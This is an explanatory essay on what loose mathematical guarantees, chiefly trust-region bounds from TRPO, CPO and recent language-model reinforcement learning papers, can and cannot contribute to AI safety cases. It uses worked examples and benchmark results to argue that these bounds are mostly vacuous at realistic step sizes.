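# What loose theoretical guarantees can and cannot contribute to AI safety cases

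## What is a safety case, and when is a guarantee loose?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have written them for decades, and since about 2024 governments and AI developers have discussed writing them for the most capable AI systems. Some of the evidence can be mathematical, such as a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a system fails or how far its behaviour can move during training. Machine learning has many such theorems, but many of them are loose, meaning that the limit is true but far above the real value, sometimes so far above it that it rules out nothing.

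### The parts of a safety case

The usual starting point is the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) repeats this definition. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They also presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

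Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The top claim of its safety case is that the sorting does not expose patients to unacceptable risk. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the model marks no more than a stated share of urgent messages as routine. The second is that a pharmacist reads every message marked routine within four hours, so a mistake delays a patient's care by hours rather than days. The argument is the reasoning from these sub-claims to the top claim, including why a short delay for a small share of urgent cases is acceptable. Test results are evidence for the claim about the model, and staffing records are evidence for the claim about the pharmacist. The operating context is adult patients writing in English, through this chain's app, to this version of the model. If the chain opens the service to children,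 it needs to revisit the case.

The "stated share" in that example is the tolerance, the largest failure rate the case allows for the claim. Tolerances vary widely. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case for a general-purpose AI system in which risk becomes unacceptable when the system has a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

The Military Aviation Authority complains that safety teams accumulate evidence and neglect the argument, and writes that "evidence without argument is meaningless". A correct proof is evidence too, so somebody still has to argue from the statement it proves to the claim about patients.

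### From mine shafts to frontier AI

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two outlets. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, compares that law with the British regulations of 1984, which followed an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976. The 1984 regulations required manufacturers to show that they had identified their major hazards and put adequate controls in place, but did not prescribe particular equipment. Cullen's reason for the change is that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, so the next one is unlikely to repeat the last, and a rule written for the last one may not prevent it.

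The nuclear industry had to produce safety cases before the offshore oil industry did. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) recounts that the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every plant to obtain a licence, and that a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Offshore operators faced a similar requirement only after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Cullen led the inquiry, and on its recommendation the regulations of 1992 made it unlawful to operate until the regulator had accepted the operator's safety case.

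The argument for using safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) starts from the limits of testing for dangerous abilities. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* noted that developers could still rely on capability tests to show that their models were unable to do certain severe kinds of harm. Much more capable models would need other arguments. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case lets the developer choose the methods, which suits a fast-moving field where a handful of companies hold most of the expertise. By September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

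Some critics doubt that safety cases have carried over well to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases tend to be made at the point of release and to rest on tests having found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the test flights are only one part of the case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the judgements will be unprincipled and the document may end up as a stamp of approval.

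A theorem is appealing in a safety case because a proof seems to be the one kind of evidence that does not rest on anyone's judgement. The AI Security Institute expects safety cases to include mathematical arguments, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods among seven families of evidence. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can work for general-purpose neural networks, since these methods have been hard to apply even to simpler software.

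### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a theorem that a quantity stays within a limit if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions, the quantity and the limit can each go wrong independently.

Suppose the pharmacy chain collects 59 urgent messages that nobody used to train or choose the model, and the model sorts all 59 correctly. The model's miss rate is the long-run share of urgent messages that it marks as routine. If that rate were 5% or more, the chance of sorting all 59 correctly would be at most 0.95 to the power 59, which is about 4.8%. The chain can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. It has to include the confidence level because an unlucky sample can produce a limit that is wrong.

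Raising 0.95 to the power 59 makes sense only if each message has the same chance of a miss and no message's result affects another's. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. It means that test cases and later cases are all independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated flips of one bent coin. The calculation gives the same number whether or not the assumption holds. Independence fails if the 59 messages come from three patients who each wrote about twenty times. If the chain tested in July, later messages may not be identically distributed, because flu season changes what people write about.

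### Distances between distributions

Other guarantees limit how far a system can move from an earlier version of itself, which requires a way to measure the distance between the two versions. A policy is a rule, here a trained model, that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For example, the old policy might choose "urgent" for a message with probability 0.9 and "routine" with probability 0.1, while the updated policy chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

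The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.1. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average of the log-ratio between the two distributions, with the weights taken from the first of them:

KL(old, new) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

Swapping the order of the two policies changes the KL divergence to about 0.044, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It also has no upper limit. KL(old, new) would be infinite if the new policy gave probability zero to something the old one sometimes did, whereas total variation distance never exceeds 1. Both numbers are for a single message. A theorem about a whole policy has to combine them across situations by taking either the average or the maximum, which can differ greatly.

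### Valid, tight, loose, vacuous, asymptotic

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the update above, this limit is about 0.135, and the true value is 0.1. The bound is valid, meaning that the true value lies within it, but slightly loose. If the new policy instead chooses "urgent" with probability 0.01, the KL divergence rises to about 3.8 and the limit to 1.38. The true distance is 0.89, so the bound is still valid, but it is vacuous because total variation distance can never exceed 1. A bound is non-vacuous if it excludes any possible value, so even a guarantee that the error rate is at most 99% is non-vacuous.

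A bound can be "tight" in two senses. It is tight for a particular system when it is close to that system's true value. Mathematicians also call a bound tight when some possible case reaches it, so that nobody could prove a better one from the same assumptions. The limit from the 59-message test is close to tight in the mathematicians' sense. A model with a true miss rate of 4.9% would pass the test about one time in twenty, so the test cannot justify a much lower limit at that level of confidence. But for a model that misses one urgent message in a thousand, the same limit is fifty times the true rate.

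An asymptotic guarantee describes how a limit behaves as something grows, such as the number of examples or decisions, and usually leaves out the constants. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use one for an AI research agent that its developers keep retraining during use. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall against a well-aligned system would be of order ρk√T, where ρ limits the damage from any one decision, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of time steps. The shortfall per step therefore shrinks as T grows, which is good to know. But "of order" hides an unknown multiplier, and without it there is no figure for the first thousand steps and nothing to hold against a tolerance. (Confusingly, the same paper uses "asymptotic guarantee" for any argument that high performance in training implies approximate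 alignment, which is a different idea.)

### Three things people mean by "worst case"

Many guarantees are loose because they cover a worst case, and the phrase "worst case" often reassures people more than it should.

In statistical learning theory, the worst case usually means the worst data distribution. The 59-message limit holds whatever patients write about, provided the messages are drawn i.i.d., but it applies only to the average miss rate across urgent messages. Suppose 2% of urgent messages concern accidental overdoses, and the model misses all of them but catches every other urgent message. Its miss rate is 2%, well under the limit, and it would pass the 59-message test about three times in ten.

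Trust-region methods train a model in small steps. Each update must stay within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one, and the theorem covers the most damaging policy in that set. If the current policy chooses "urgent" for that message with probability 0.9 and total variation distance may not exceed 0.1, then every permitted policy chooses it with probability at least 0.8. The update that training actually produces may be much less damaging than the worst case. Here too, the quantity in the theorem is typically an average, the expected reward over everything the policy does.

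A safety engineer often wants a worst-case guarantee over inputs, for example, that no message, however oddly worded, leads the model to mark an overdose as routine. Neither of the other kinds of theorem provides this. The gap matters less in the "low-stakes" uses to which Buhl and colleagues restrict their debate sketch, where a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm and the average is therefore the right thing to limit. It matters more where a single action can cause such harm, because the average can look excellent until that action happens.

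### Loose compared with what?

Suppose the pharmacy's model misses 0.1% of urgent messages, though nobody knows this, and the proven limit is 5%. If a pharmacist rereads the routine pile within four hours, the chain might be able to justify a tolerance of 10%. The 5% limit is then enough to support the sub-claim. Although it is fifty times the true rate, a tighter proof would support the same decision. If the pharmacist rereads the pile only the next morning and the tolerance is 1%, the 5% limit is too high to support the sub-claim. It still gives no reason to think the model is bad, because it is an upper limit and not an estimate. The chain would need better evidence, such as 299 urgent messages without a miss, which would bring the limit down to 1%.

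So looseness matters relative to the tolerance. This is convenient, because the gap between a bound and the true value is something an assessor usually cannot measure (anyone who knew the true value would have no need of the bound), while the bound and the tolerance are both on paper. Being below the tolerance is not sufficient, though, and three checks together decide whether a guarantee supports a claim:

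1. Do the assumptions hold? For the pharmacy this means asking where the 59 messages came from, and whether next winter's will resemble them.
2. Is the number below the tolerance? A vacuous bound always fails here, and an asymptotic one without constants has no number to compare.
3. Is the bounded quantity the one the claim is about? A limit on the average miss rate supports a claim about the average miss rate. If the claim is that no overdose message goes astray, the limit does not support it, and would not even if the number were 0.1%.

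## What do trust-region theorems promise, and how large are the numbers?

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by letting it act, scoring the results and shifting it towards the actions that scored well. The data for each shift come from the old policy, so they may be a poor guide if the shift is large and the new policy reaches situations the old one rarely met. Trust-region theorems bound how much reward an update can lose, or how much extra harm it can cause, in terms of the distance between the two policies. A safety case could use such a bound to support a claim that no single update takes the system past a stated level of harm. The theorems are valid, but at the settings people train with, the bounds are far larger than the worst loss or harm that is possible anyway.

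### An identity and a substitution

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a hospital. In each state s (where it is and what is around it), its policy picks an action a, and the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1. J(old) is the old policy's expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no policy can have a total above 100.

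The advantage A(s, a) is what the old policy would gain by taking action a once in state s and then going back to its usual behaviour. In 2002 Kakade and Langford used it to write the difference between two policies exactly, in the performance difference identity:

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a), with states and actions both from the new policy

The proof adds up the discounted advantages over a run by the new policy. Each advantage equals the reward received plus the change in what the old policy would expect to earn from there on. In the sum, these changes cancel except for the starting value, J(old), which is subtracted from the rewards. The total is J(new) − J(old).

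The identity is exact but hard to use, because nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it has run. Trust-region methods therefore use a surrogate, L(new), which is the same average with the states taken from the old policy. Suppose the old policy spends 1% of its time in the loading bay, the new policy spends 10%, and the new policy's actions there have an average advantage of −0.5. Those actions lower the true difference by 5 (100 × 0.10 × 0.5) but lower the surrogate by only 0.5 (100 × 0.01 × 0.5).

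### The penalty for the substitution

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), proved a limit on this error that holds for any two policies:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L(new) − 4γε/(1 − γ)² × α²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. Both policies can be run from the same random seed so that, in any state, they pick different actions with probability at most α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement. It goes wrong only if the policies disagree again after the first disagreement has led them to different states. The probability of two disagreements is of order α², which is why the bound contains α². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors over all the steps. The other appears because the chance of an earlier disagreement grows with every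 step.

At γ = 0.99 the coefficient is 39,600ε. Schulman and colleagues then replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state, which keeps the bound valid. The surrogate gain cannot exceed 200εα, so the bound cannot guarantee a gain for any update with a maximum KL above about 0.000013, whatever ε is. In their experiments, they allowed a mean KL of 0.01, almost 800 times as much.

A maximum over states is also awkward in itself, because nobody can check every state a robot might meet. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average over the states that the old policy visits:

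J(new) − J(old) ≥ L(new) − 2γε′/(1 − γ)² × average total variation distance

The bound still includes a maximum, but it is now in ε′, the largest magnitude of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

### About 1,400 times an unknown number

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), applied this bound to safety. Besides a reward, each step has a cost, and J_C is the expected discounted total cost. In their simulations a robot pays a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe area, and J_C must stay below a limit d. Each update picks the policy with the best surrogate reward among those that meet two conditions: the predicted cost is at most d, and the mean KL divergence from the old policy is at most a step size δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most √(δ/2). Putting this into the bound gives two results. Their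 Proposition 1 limits the loss of reward from one update:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) × γε′/(1 − γ)²

Proposition 2 limits the cost:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, meaning the most that the new policy's choice of action in any state changes the expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying it is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400.

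With costs between 0 and 1 per step, J_C cannot exceed 100 whatever the robot does. If d is 10, the bound is therefore informative only when ε_C is below 90/1,400, or about 0.064. At ε_C = 0.01 the bound is 24, and at 0.001 it is 11.4, which a safety case might be able to use. But even keeping ε_C below 0.064 is demanding. For example, a robot might be at the edge of the unsafe area, where stepping over adds 1 to its future cost and staying put adds nothing. If an update raises the probability of stepping over by 7 percentage points, ε_C is at least 0.07 and the bound exceeds 100. A step size of 0.01 permits an average shift of about 7 percentage points, and the shift in any one state can be much larger.

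Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600 and the highest possible total to 200. The threshold for ε_C then falls to about 0.034.

Nobody measures ε_C, since that would mean examining every state. Achiam's 2016 paper acknowledges the same difficulty in its own method. One can instead use a worst-case value, which may make the steps too small, or a plausible guess, which may let performance fall.

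The two propositions also differ over a whole training run. Losses of reward can add up because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and the TRPO experiments on simulated robots used 200 updates. As long as some permitted policy still meets the constraint, the worst-case cost does not grow from one update to the next, because CPO applies the same limit d each time.

### Between the theorem and the algorithm

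The algorithms that people run depart from the procedure that Schulman and colleagues analysed in several ways:

- The theorem justifies subtracting a penalty for distance. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty led to "prohibitively small steps", so they dropped it and set a fixed limit on distance instead, which allows much larger steps.
- The theorem uses the maximum KL divergence over states. The algorithm limits the mean, which it can estimate from the states it has visited.
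- The theorem takes the advantages as known exactly. The algorithm estimates them from samples.
- The theorem assumes an exact solution to the optimisation problem. The algorithm replaces the objective with a straight-line approximation and the KL limit with a quadratic one, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates look acceptable.

CPO's propositions deal with the first two departures, since they hold for a fixed limit on mean KL, but they no longer guarantee improvement and only bound the worst-case loss. The other two departures remain. Achiam's 2016 paper gives a version of the bound for estimated advantages, with an extra penalty that grows with the estimation error, but calculating that error requires the true advantages. The CPO paper warns that the algorithm can take a bad step and break the constraint, so it includes a recovery procedure. It also adds a safety margin by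 constraining an inflated version of the cost, which is sensible, but the size of the margin does not come from the theorem.

### Thousands of tokens and no discount

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and training often gives a single reward for the finished response, with no discounting (γ = 1). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite, so the bounds for language models use the number of tokens, T, instead.

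The policies usually differ somewhat even before an update. Developers generate responses with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software, and the two can give different probabilities from the same weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it uses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a change can take a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

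If the two policies differ by at most α at each token, then by token t the distribution of preceding text has drifted by at most (t − 1)α. Token t therefore adds at most 4α²(t − 1) to the surrogate's error, and summing over T tokens gives the classical bound, 2T(T − 1)α². By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most T(T − 1) times the maximum KL per token. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001, Li and colleagues get an error bound of 1,677, while the reward is at most 1.

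They then derive several tighter bounds by limiting the drift differently.

| Bound | How it limits the drift | Growth with T | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds up the maximum distance, token by token | T² | 1,677 |
| Coupling | The same, but never lets the drift exceed 1 | T | 113.8 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Adds up the maximum KL, then applies Pinsker | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Mixed, KL version | Uses the KL divergence between whole responses | T | 8.2 |
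| Mixed, total variation version | Uses the total variation distance between whole responses | T | 4.1 |

The mixed bounds need more information than the maximum KL. In the illustration, the figure of 8.2 assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 between whole responses. The figure of 4.1 assumes total variation distances of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 between whole responses.

Going from 1,677 to 4.1 is a 409-fold improvement, but the guarantee is still vacuous because the true change can't be larger than 1 in either direction. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.02, the guarantee only places the true change between −4.08 and 4.12. Li and colleagues describe their method as enabling the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses, which is true of the formulas only at smaller distances than the ones in their illustration.

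If only the maximum KL is known, the best formula for the bound is (4/3) × T^1.5 × KL, and the bound drops below 1 when the maximum KL is under about 0.0000029, roughly a thirty-fifth of the illustrated value. If both total variation distances are known, their product has to fall to about a quarter of its illustrated value to bring the bound below 1. To guarantee an improvement when the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.01, the bound has to be below 0.01, which requires a maximum KL below about 0.00000003 if only the maximum KL is known. Li and colleagues set the threshold on maximum KL at 0.05 in their training runs. At 4,096 tokens, that threshold alone gives a bound of about 2,600.

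The illustration assumes a total variation distance of 0.05 between whole responses. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, that assumption alone means the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05. A safety case that only has to limit the damage from an update can use this limit, which is about 80 times lower than the theorem's, though somebody would still have to establish the distance of 0.05. The theorem is useful only for showing that an update is an improvement, and it cannot do that at these distances.

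### Why an average cannot control a maximum

Li and colleagues use a maximum over contexts in all their bounds, and they prove that no formula can derive a limit on that maximum from a small average. For example, two policies might have a KL divergence of 1 in one context, which occurs with probability p, and 0 in every other context. The maximum is 1 however small p is, while the KL divergence between whole responses is p. If the context occurs once in a million responses, the average is one millionth, and an assessor looking only at averages would conclude that the policies are practically identical.

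The algorithm therefore calculates the KL divergence at every token of each sampled response and excludes the whole response from the update if the divergence at any token exceeds the threshold. The guarantee applies only if the KL divergence is within the threshold in every context the model could reach, including those that were not sampled.

This makes the precondition testable. If it holds, no response exceeds the threshold and the algorithm rejects nothing, so a single rejected response shows that the precondition is false for that update and the bound no longer applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a high acceptance rate does not make the bound approximately right, because the few rejected responses can account for a large part of the surrogate. They still recommend keeping acceptance above 70% as a check on the precondition, although at 70% three in ten responses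 are rejected and, strictly, each of them shows that the precondition is false.

Full acceptance does not rule out rare violations. If 3,000 independently sampled responses are all accepted, the calculation used for the pharmacy's 59 messages shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.1% of responses would exceed the threshold, so the one-in-a-million context could still exist. Even so, a safety case benefits from an assumption that routine training data can refute, and most assumptions in this family of theorems have no such test.

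Li and colleagues also give a bound without the precondition. It subtracts three terms from the predicted gain: the share of rejected responses, the total variation distance between whole responses, and a further error term. With 30% of responses rejected, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 0.3, on a scale with a maximum of 1, before the bound could guarantee that a single update is an improvement.

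### Averages and positions in the 2026 bounds

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid the T² growth or reduce its effect. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the classical bound for language models alongside an alternative based on average distance. For rewards of size at most ξ, the alternative is:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L(new) − 4ξS

S is the total variation distance added up over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. (They call it an average token-level distance, but it is a sum over tokens, so it still tends to grow with length.)

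This bound is much smaller than the classical one for long responses, but it can never guarantee a gain. The surrogate is at most 2ξS, so the right-hand side is at most −2ξS for any update. The bound is also unnecessary for limiting losses, because a lemma in the same paper shows that the total variation distance between whole responses is at most S, which alone limits any loss to 2ξS.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an early change does more damage than a late one, because every later token depends on it. In their bound, the weight on a change at token t is proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Their method therefore sets a stricter threshold for early tokens and adds a running budget for the average distance so far. The penalty becomes:

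2ξT(T − 1) × δ × δ_b/w_min

Here δ is the threshold on total variation distance at the first token, δ_b is the budget for the running average, and w_min sets how far the threshold loosens by the last token. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, they used δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015 and w_min = 0.8. With a reward of at most 1, the penalty is about 360,000. A uniform threshold of 0.15 would give about 2.9 million, so allowing for position and history makes the penalty about eight times smaller, but it is still far larger than the maximum reward. With the same thresholds, Qi and colleagues' penalty is at most about 540.

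The bounds that multiply two distances can guarantee an improvement, but only for steps far smaller than anyone takes. The bound that is linear in distance gives lower numbers at realistic steps, but it cannot guarantee an improvement for a step of any size.

An update may also leave the policies further apart than the thresholds allow. When a token is over its threshold, both 2026 methods drop its contribution to the update if that contribution would push the policies further apart. Li and colleagues object to token-level masking in general, arguing that ignoring a token in the update does not change the distance between the two policies at that token. Updates from other tokens change the same weights and can increase that distance further. Citing Mao and colleagues' theorem for a particular update would require measuring the distances after the update and showing that they stayed within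 the thresholds. Even then, the theorem would only guarantee that the surrogate's error is at most 360,000.

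## Did trust-region guarantees predict how trained agents behaved?

Anyone citing the trust-region theorems would hope that the algorithms derived from them keep agents within their constraints and improve them with each update. In experiments, the algorithms often fail to do this. These failures can hardly contradict the theorems, because the bounds allow almost any outcome.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each 1,000-step episode. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Each method had three training runs per environment, with different random seeds.

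Two of the comparison methods, TRPO and its simpler successor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), ignored costs altogether. The other two were Lagrangian versions of these. A Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. During training, it raises the penalty while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. It has no equivalent of CPO's bound on the cost after each update.

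The table gives average reward and violation relative to PPO. Violation is the excess over the limit of 25, so 0 means the method met the limit and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Doggo is a four-legged robot that appears in six of the environments.

| Method | Reward, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Reward, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
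| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.132 | 0.69 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.55 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.019 |

CPO's constraint violations were 59% as large as PPO's, compared with 2% or 3% for the Lagrangian methods. On Doggo, CPO's violations were slightly worse than PPO's, even though PPO was not trained to avoid them.

Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that these environments are harder than those in the original CPO paper, whose results had favoured CPO. Achiam was first author of that paper and joint first author of this one, so the result is unlikely to be due to careless work by a rival team. However, the team tuned the methods by hand and warned that each might do better with more tuning. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had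 used.

CPO also earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods. They earned almost none on Doggo, which suggests that they stayed safe there largely by not doing the task. But this doesn't fully explain their lower violations, because with the simplest robot TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward with a violation of only 0.014, while CPO matched PPO's reward with a violation of 0.353. If a safety case claims that the average cost stays below 25, a high reward does not make up for exceeding that limit.

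None of this contradicts CPO's theorem. At typical step sizes, the theorem's bound is so loose that it would still hold if CPO had exceeded 25 in every environment.

The Lagrangian methods probably did better because they react to measured costs. CPO uses estimates to compute its penalty from scratch at each update, so if those estimates are consistently too optimistic, it sets the penalty too low every time. A Lagrangian penalty keeps growing as long as the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the reason.

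A later benchmark, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), found a similar ranking when it compared seven safe-learning methods and plain TRPO on eight types of robot, with a cost target of zero. As a family, the Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, followed by CPO and its variant PCPO, although *GUARD* notes that the Lagrangian methods have no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint and that CPO has a worst-case bound. CPO-type methods learned safe behaviour on simple robots but had trouble on complicated ones. However, one method that *GUARD* groups with the Lagrangian family did badly on both reward and safety, and the family as a whole earned little reward with robot arms. Both Lagrangian and CPO-type methods had difficulty reaching zero violations.

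### Did raising the surrogate raise the reward?

The improvement theorems limit the gap between the surrogate and the true change in reward. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured both on simulated walking tasks. At several points in training, they moved the policy along the direction of its next update and, at each position, calculated the surrogate and estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs.

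Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose and fell roughly together. Later, with the roughly 2,000 state-action pairs these algorithms normally use per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. When Ilyas and colleagues used several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better. So much of TRPO's mismatch came from sampling error, which the theorem leaves out by treating the advantages as known. PPO's steps, however, consistently led to lower true reward even with the larger samples.

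They also compared the gradient (the direction in which to change the network's weights) estimated from a normal-sized sample with one estimated from ten million state-action pairs. The two correlated poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The agents still improved over training as a whole, but some updates helped and others hurt, whereas the theorems describe improvement at every step. A safety case that relied on no single update doing harm could not use this overall improvement as evidence.

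### How much of the success came from the trust region?

PPO replaces TRPO's limit on KL divergence with clipping. For each action in the data, it takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an action that turned out well had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 would not improve PPO's objective any further.

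In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and normalising the observations. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. On a one-legged hopping robot, the details raised TRPO's reward from 2,043 to 2,466 and PPO's from 2,142 to 2,513. Switching between TRPO and PPO while keeping the details the same changed the reward by at most 99. On the other two tasks, the largest effect of the details was about twice the largest effect of the algorithm.

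They then removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of the other details. Without clipping, the reward was about the same on a humanoid robot (831, against 806 with clipping) but lower on a two-legged walker (2,867 against 3,292). Clipping therefore helped somewhat but was not the main reason for PPO's advantage over TRPO.

Clipping also failed to keep the ratios in range. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratio consistently exceeded the limit, while the mean KL divergence stayed small. Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, which can carry some ratios well past the limit. Once a ratio is past the limit, clipping removes the incentive to push it further but does nothing to bring it back. A small mean KL in a training log therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the probabilities of particular actions.

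Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, propose a different explanation for the success of both algorithms. Alongside the policy, these methods train a value network to predict the total reward from each state, and they use its predictions to estimate advantages. TRPO and PPO update this network many times per batch of data, while the plain policy gradient method, which has no trust region, traditionally updates it once. Wang, Zhang and Gao gave the plain method more value updates and changed nothing else. With 50 or more per batch, it matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two others. On the hopping robot, a version with 100 value updates reached a reward of about 2,600 after five million steps, compared with about 1,970 for PPO.

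The two wins are less impressive than they look, because PPO did much better with non-default settings on those robots. Wang and colleagues also limit the claim to continuous control (tasks such as moving a robot's joints), so it may not apply to language models.

The same study compared trust regions directly on the hopping robot. Standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, broke its ratio limit throughout training. A version that made only one pass stayed within the limit but earned less reward. The plain policy gradient also stayed within it, because one policy step per batch changes the policy only a little. Small steps may therefore still matter, but the experiments undermine the idea that TRPO and PPO succeed because they enforce a trust region. A safety case that cited their success as evidence for the theorem would attribute that success to the wrong cause.

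### When a language model's two copies disagree

The theorems use the distance between the policy that generated the data and the updated policy. In the textbook version, this distance starts at zero, and a small enough step keeps it small. For language models, it starts above zero because the software that generates the data and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities from the same weights.

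Li and colleagues trace part of the difference to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total, and the two programs add in different orders and store numbers at different precisions. Some training systems also generate responses with weights that are several updates old. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but in a mixture-of-experts model rounding can cut a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, which means a KL divergence of at least 5.9 at that token. No choice of step size can fix this, because the two policies are already that far apart before the update.

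Clipping can make the problem worse. Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, a ratio of 900. If the response scored well, clipping removes the token's contribution to the update. If it scored badly, PPO leaves the contribution unclipped so that the update can reverse training that made a bad action more likely. Here the ratio came from rounding, but the update still multiplies the push against the token by 900.

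Li and colleagues tested their alternative, which drops whole responses, by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and scoring it on the 2025 AIME competition. They used one program to generate responses and another to train the model, and tracked how far the two programs' probabilities for the same responses differed. With PPO's clipping, this gap grew and the score fell. Training stayed stable when they dropped every response in which any token had a KL divergence above 0.05, and also when they instead dropped every response whose average KL per token was above 0.001.

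The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the paper's worked example, where even the best bound was vacuous. The table shows what happened in each filtered run and the bound its thresholds imply for a 4,096-token response. These bounds come from putting the thresholds into the paper's formulas, on the generous assumption that every possible response meets them.

| Largest KL allowed | Outcome of training | Bound on the surrogate's error |
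|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at any token | Stable | About 2,600 |
| 0.001 on average | Stable | About 370 |
| 0.1 at any token | Failed | About 3,700 |
| 0.002 on average | Failed | About 520 |
| 0.1 at any token and 0.002 on average | Succeeded | About 520 |

The reward is at most 1, so none of these bounds guarantees anything. They also do not rank the runs correctly. A run with a bound of 2,600 was stable, while of two runs with a bound of 520, one failed and one succeeded. Within each type of filter, the stricter threshold did better, as the theory suggests, but that is only two comparisons on one model.

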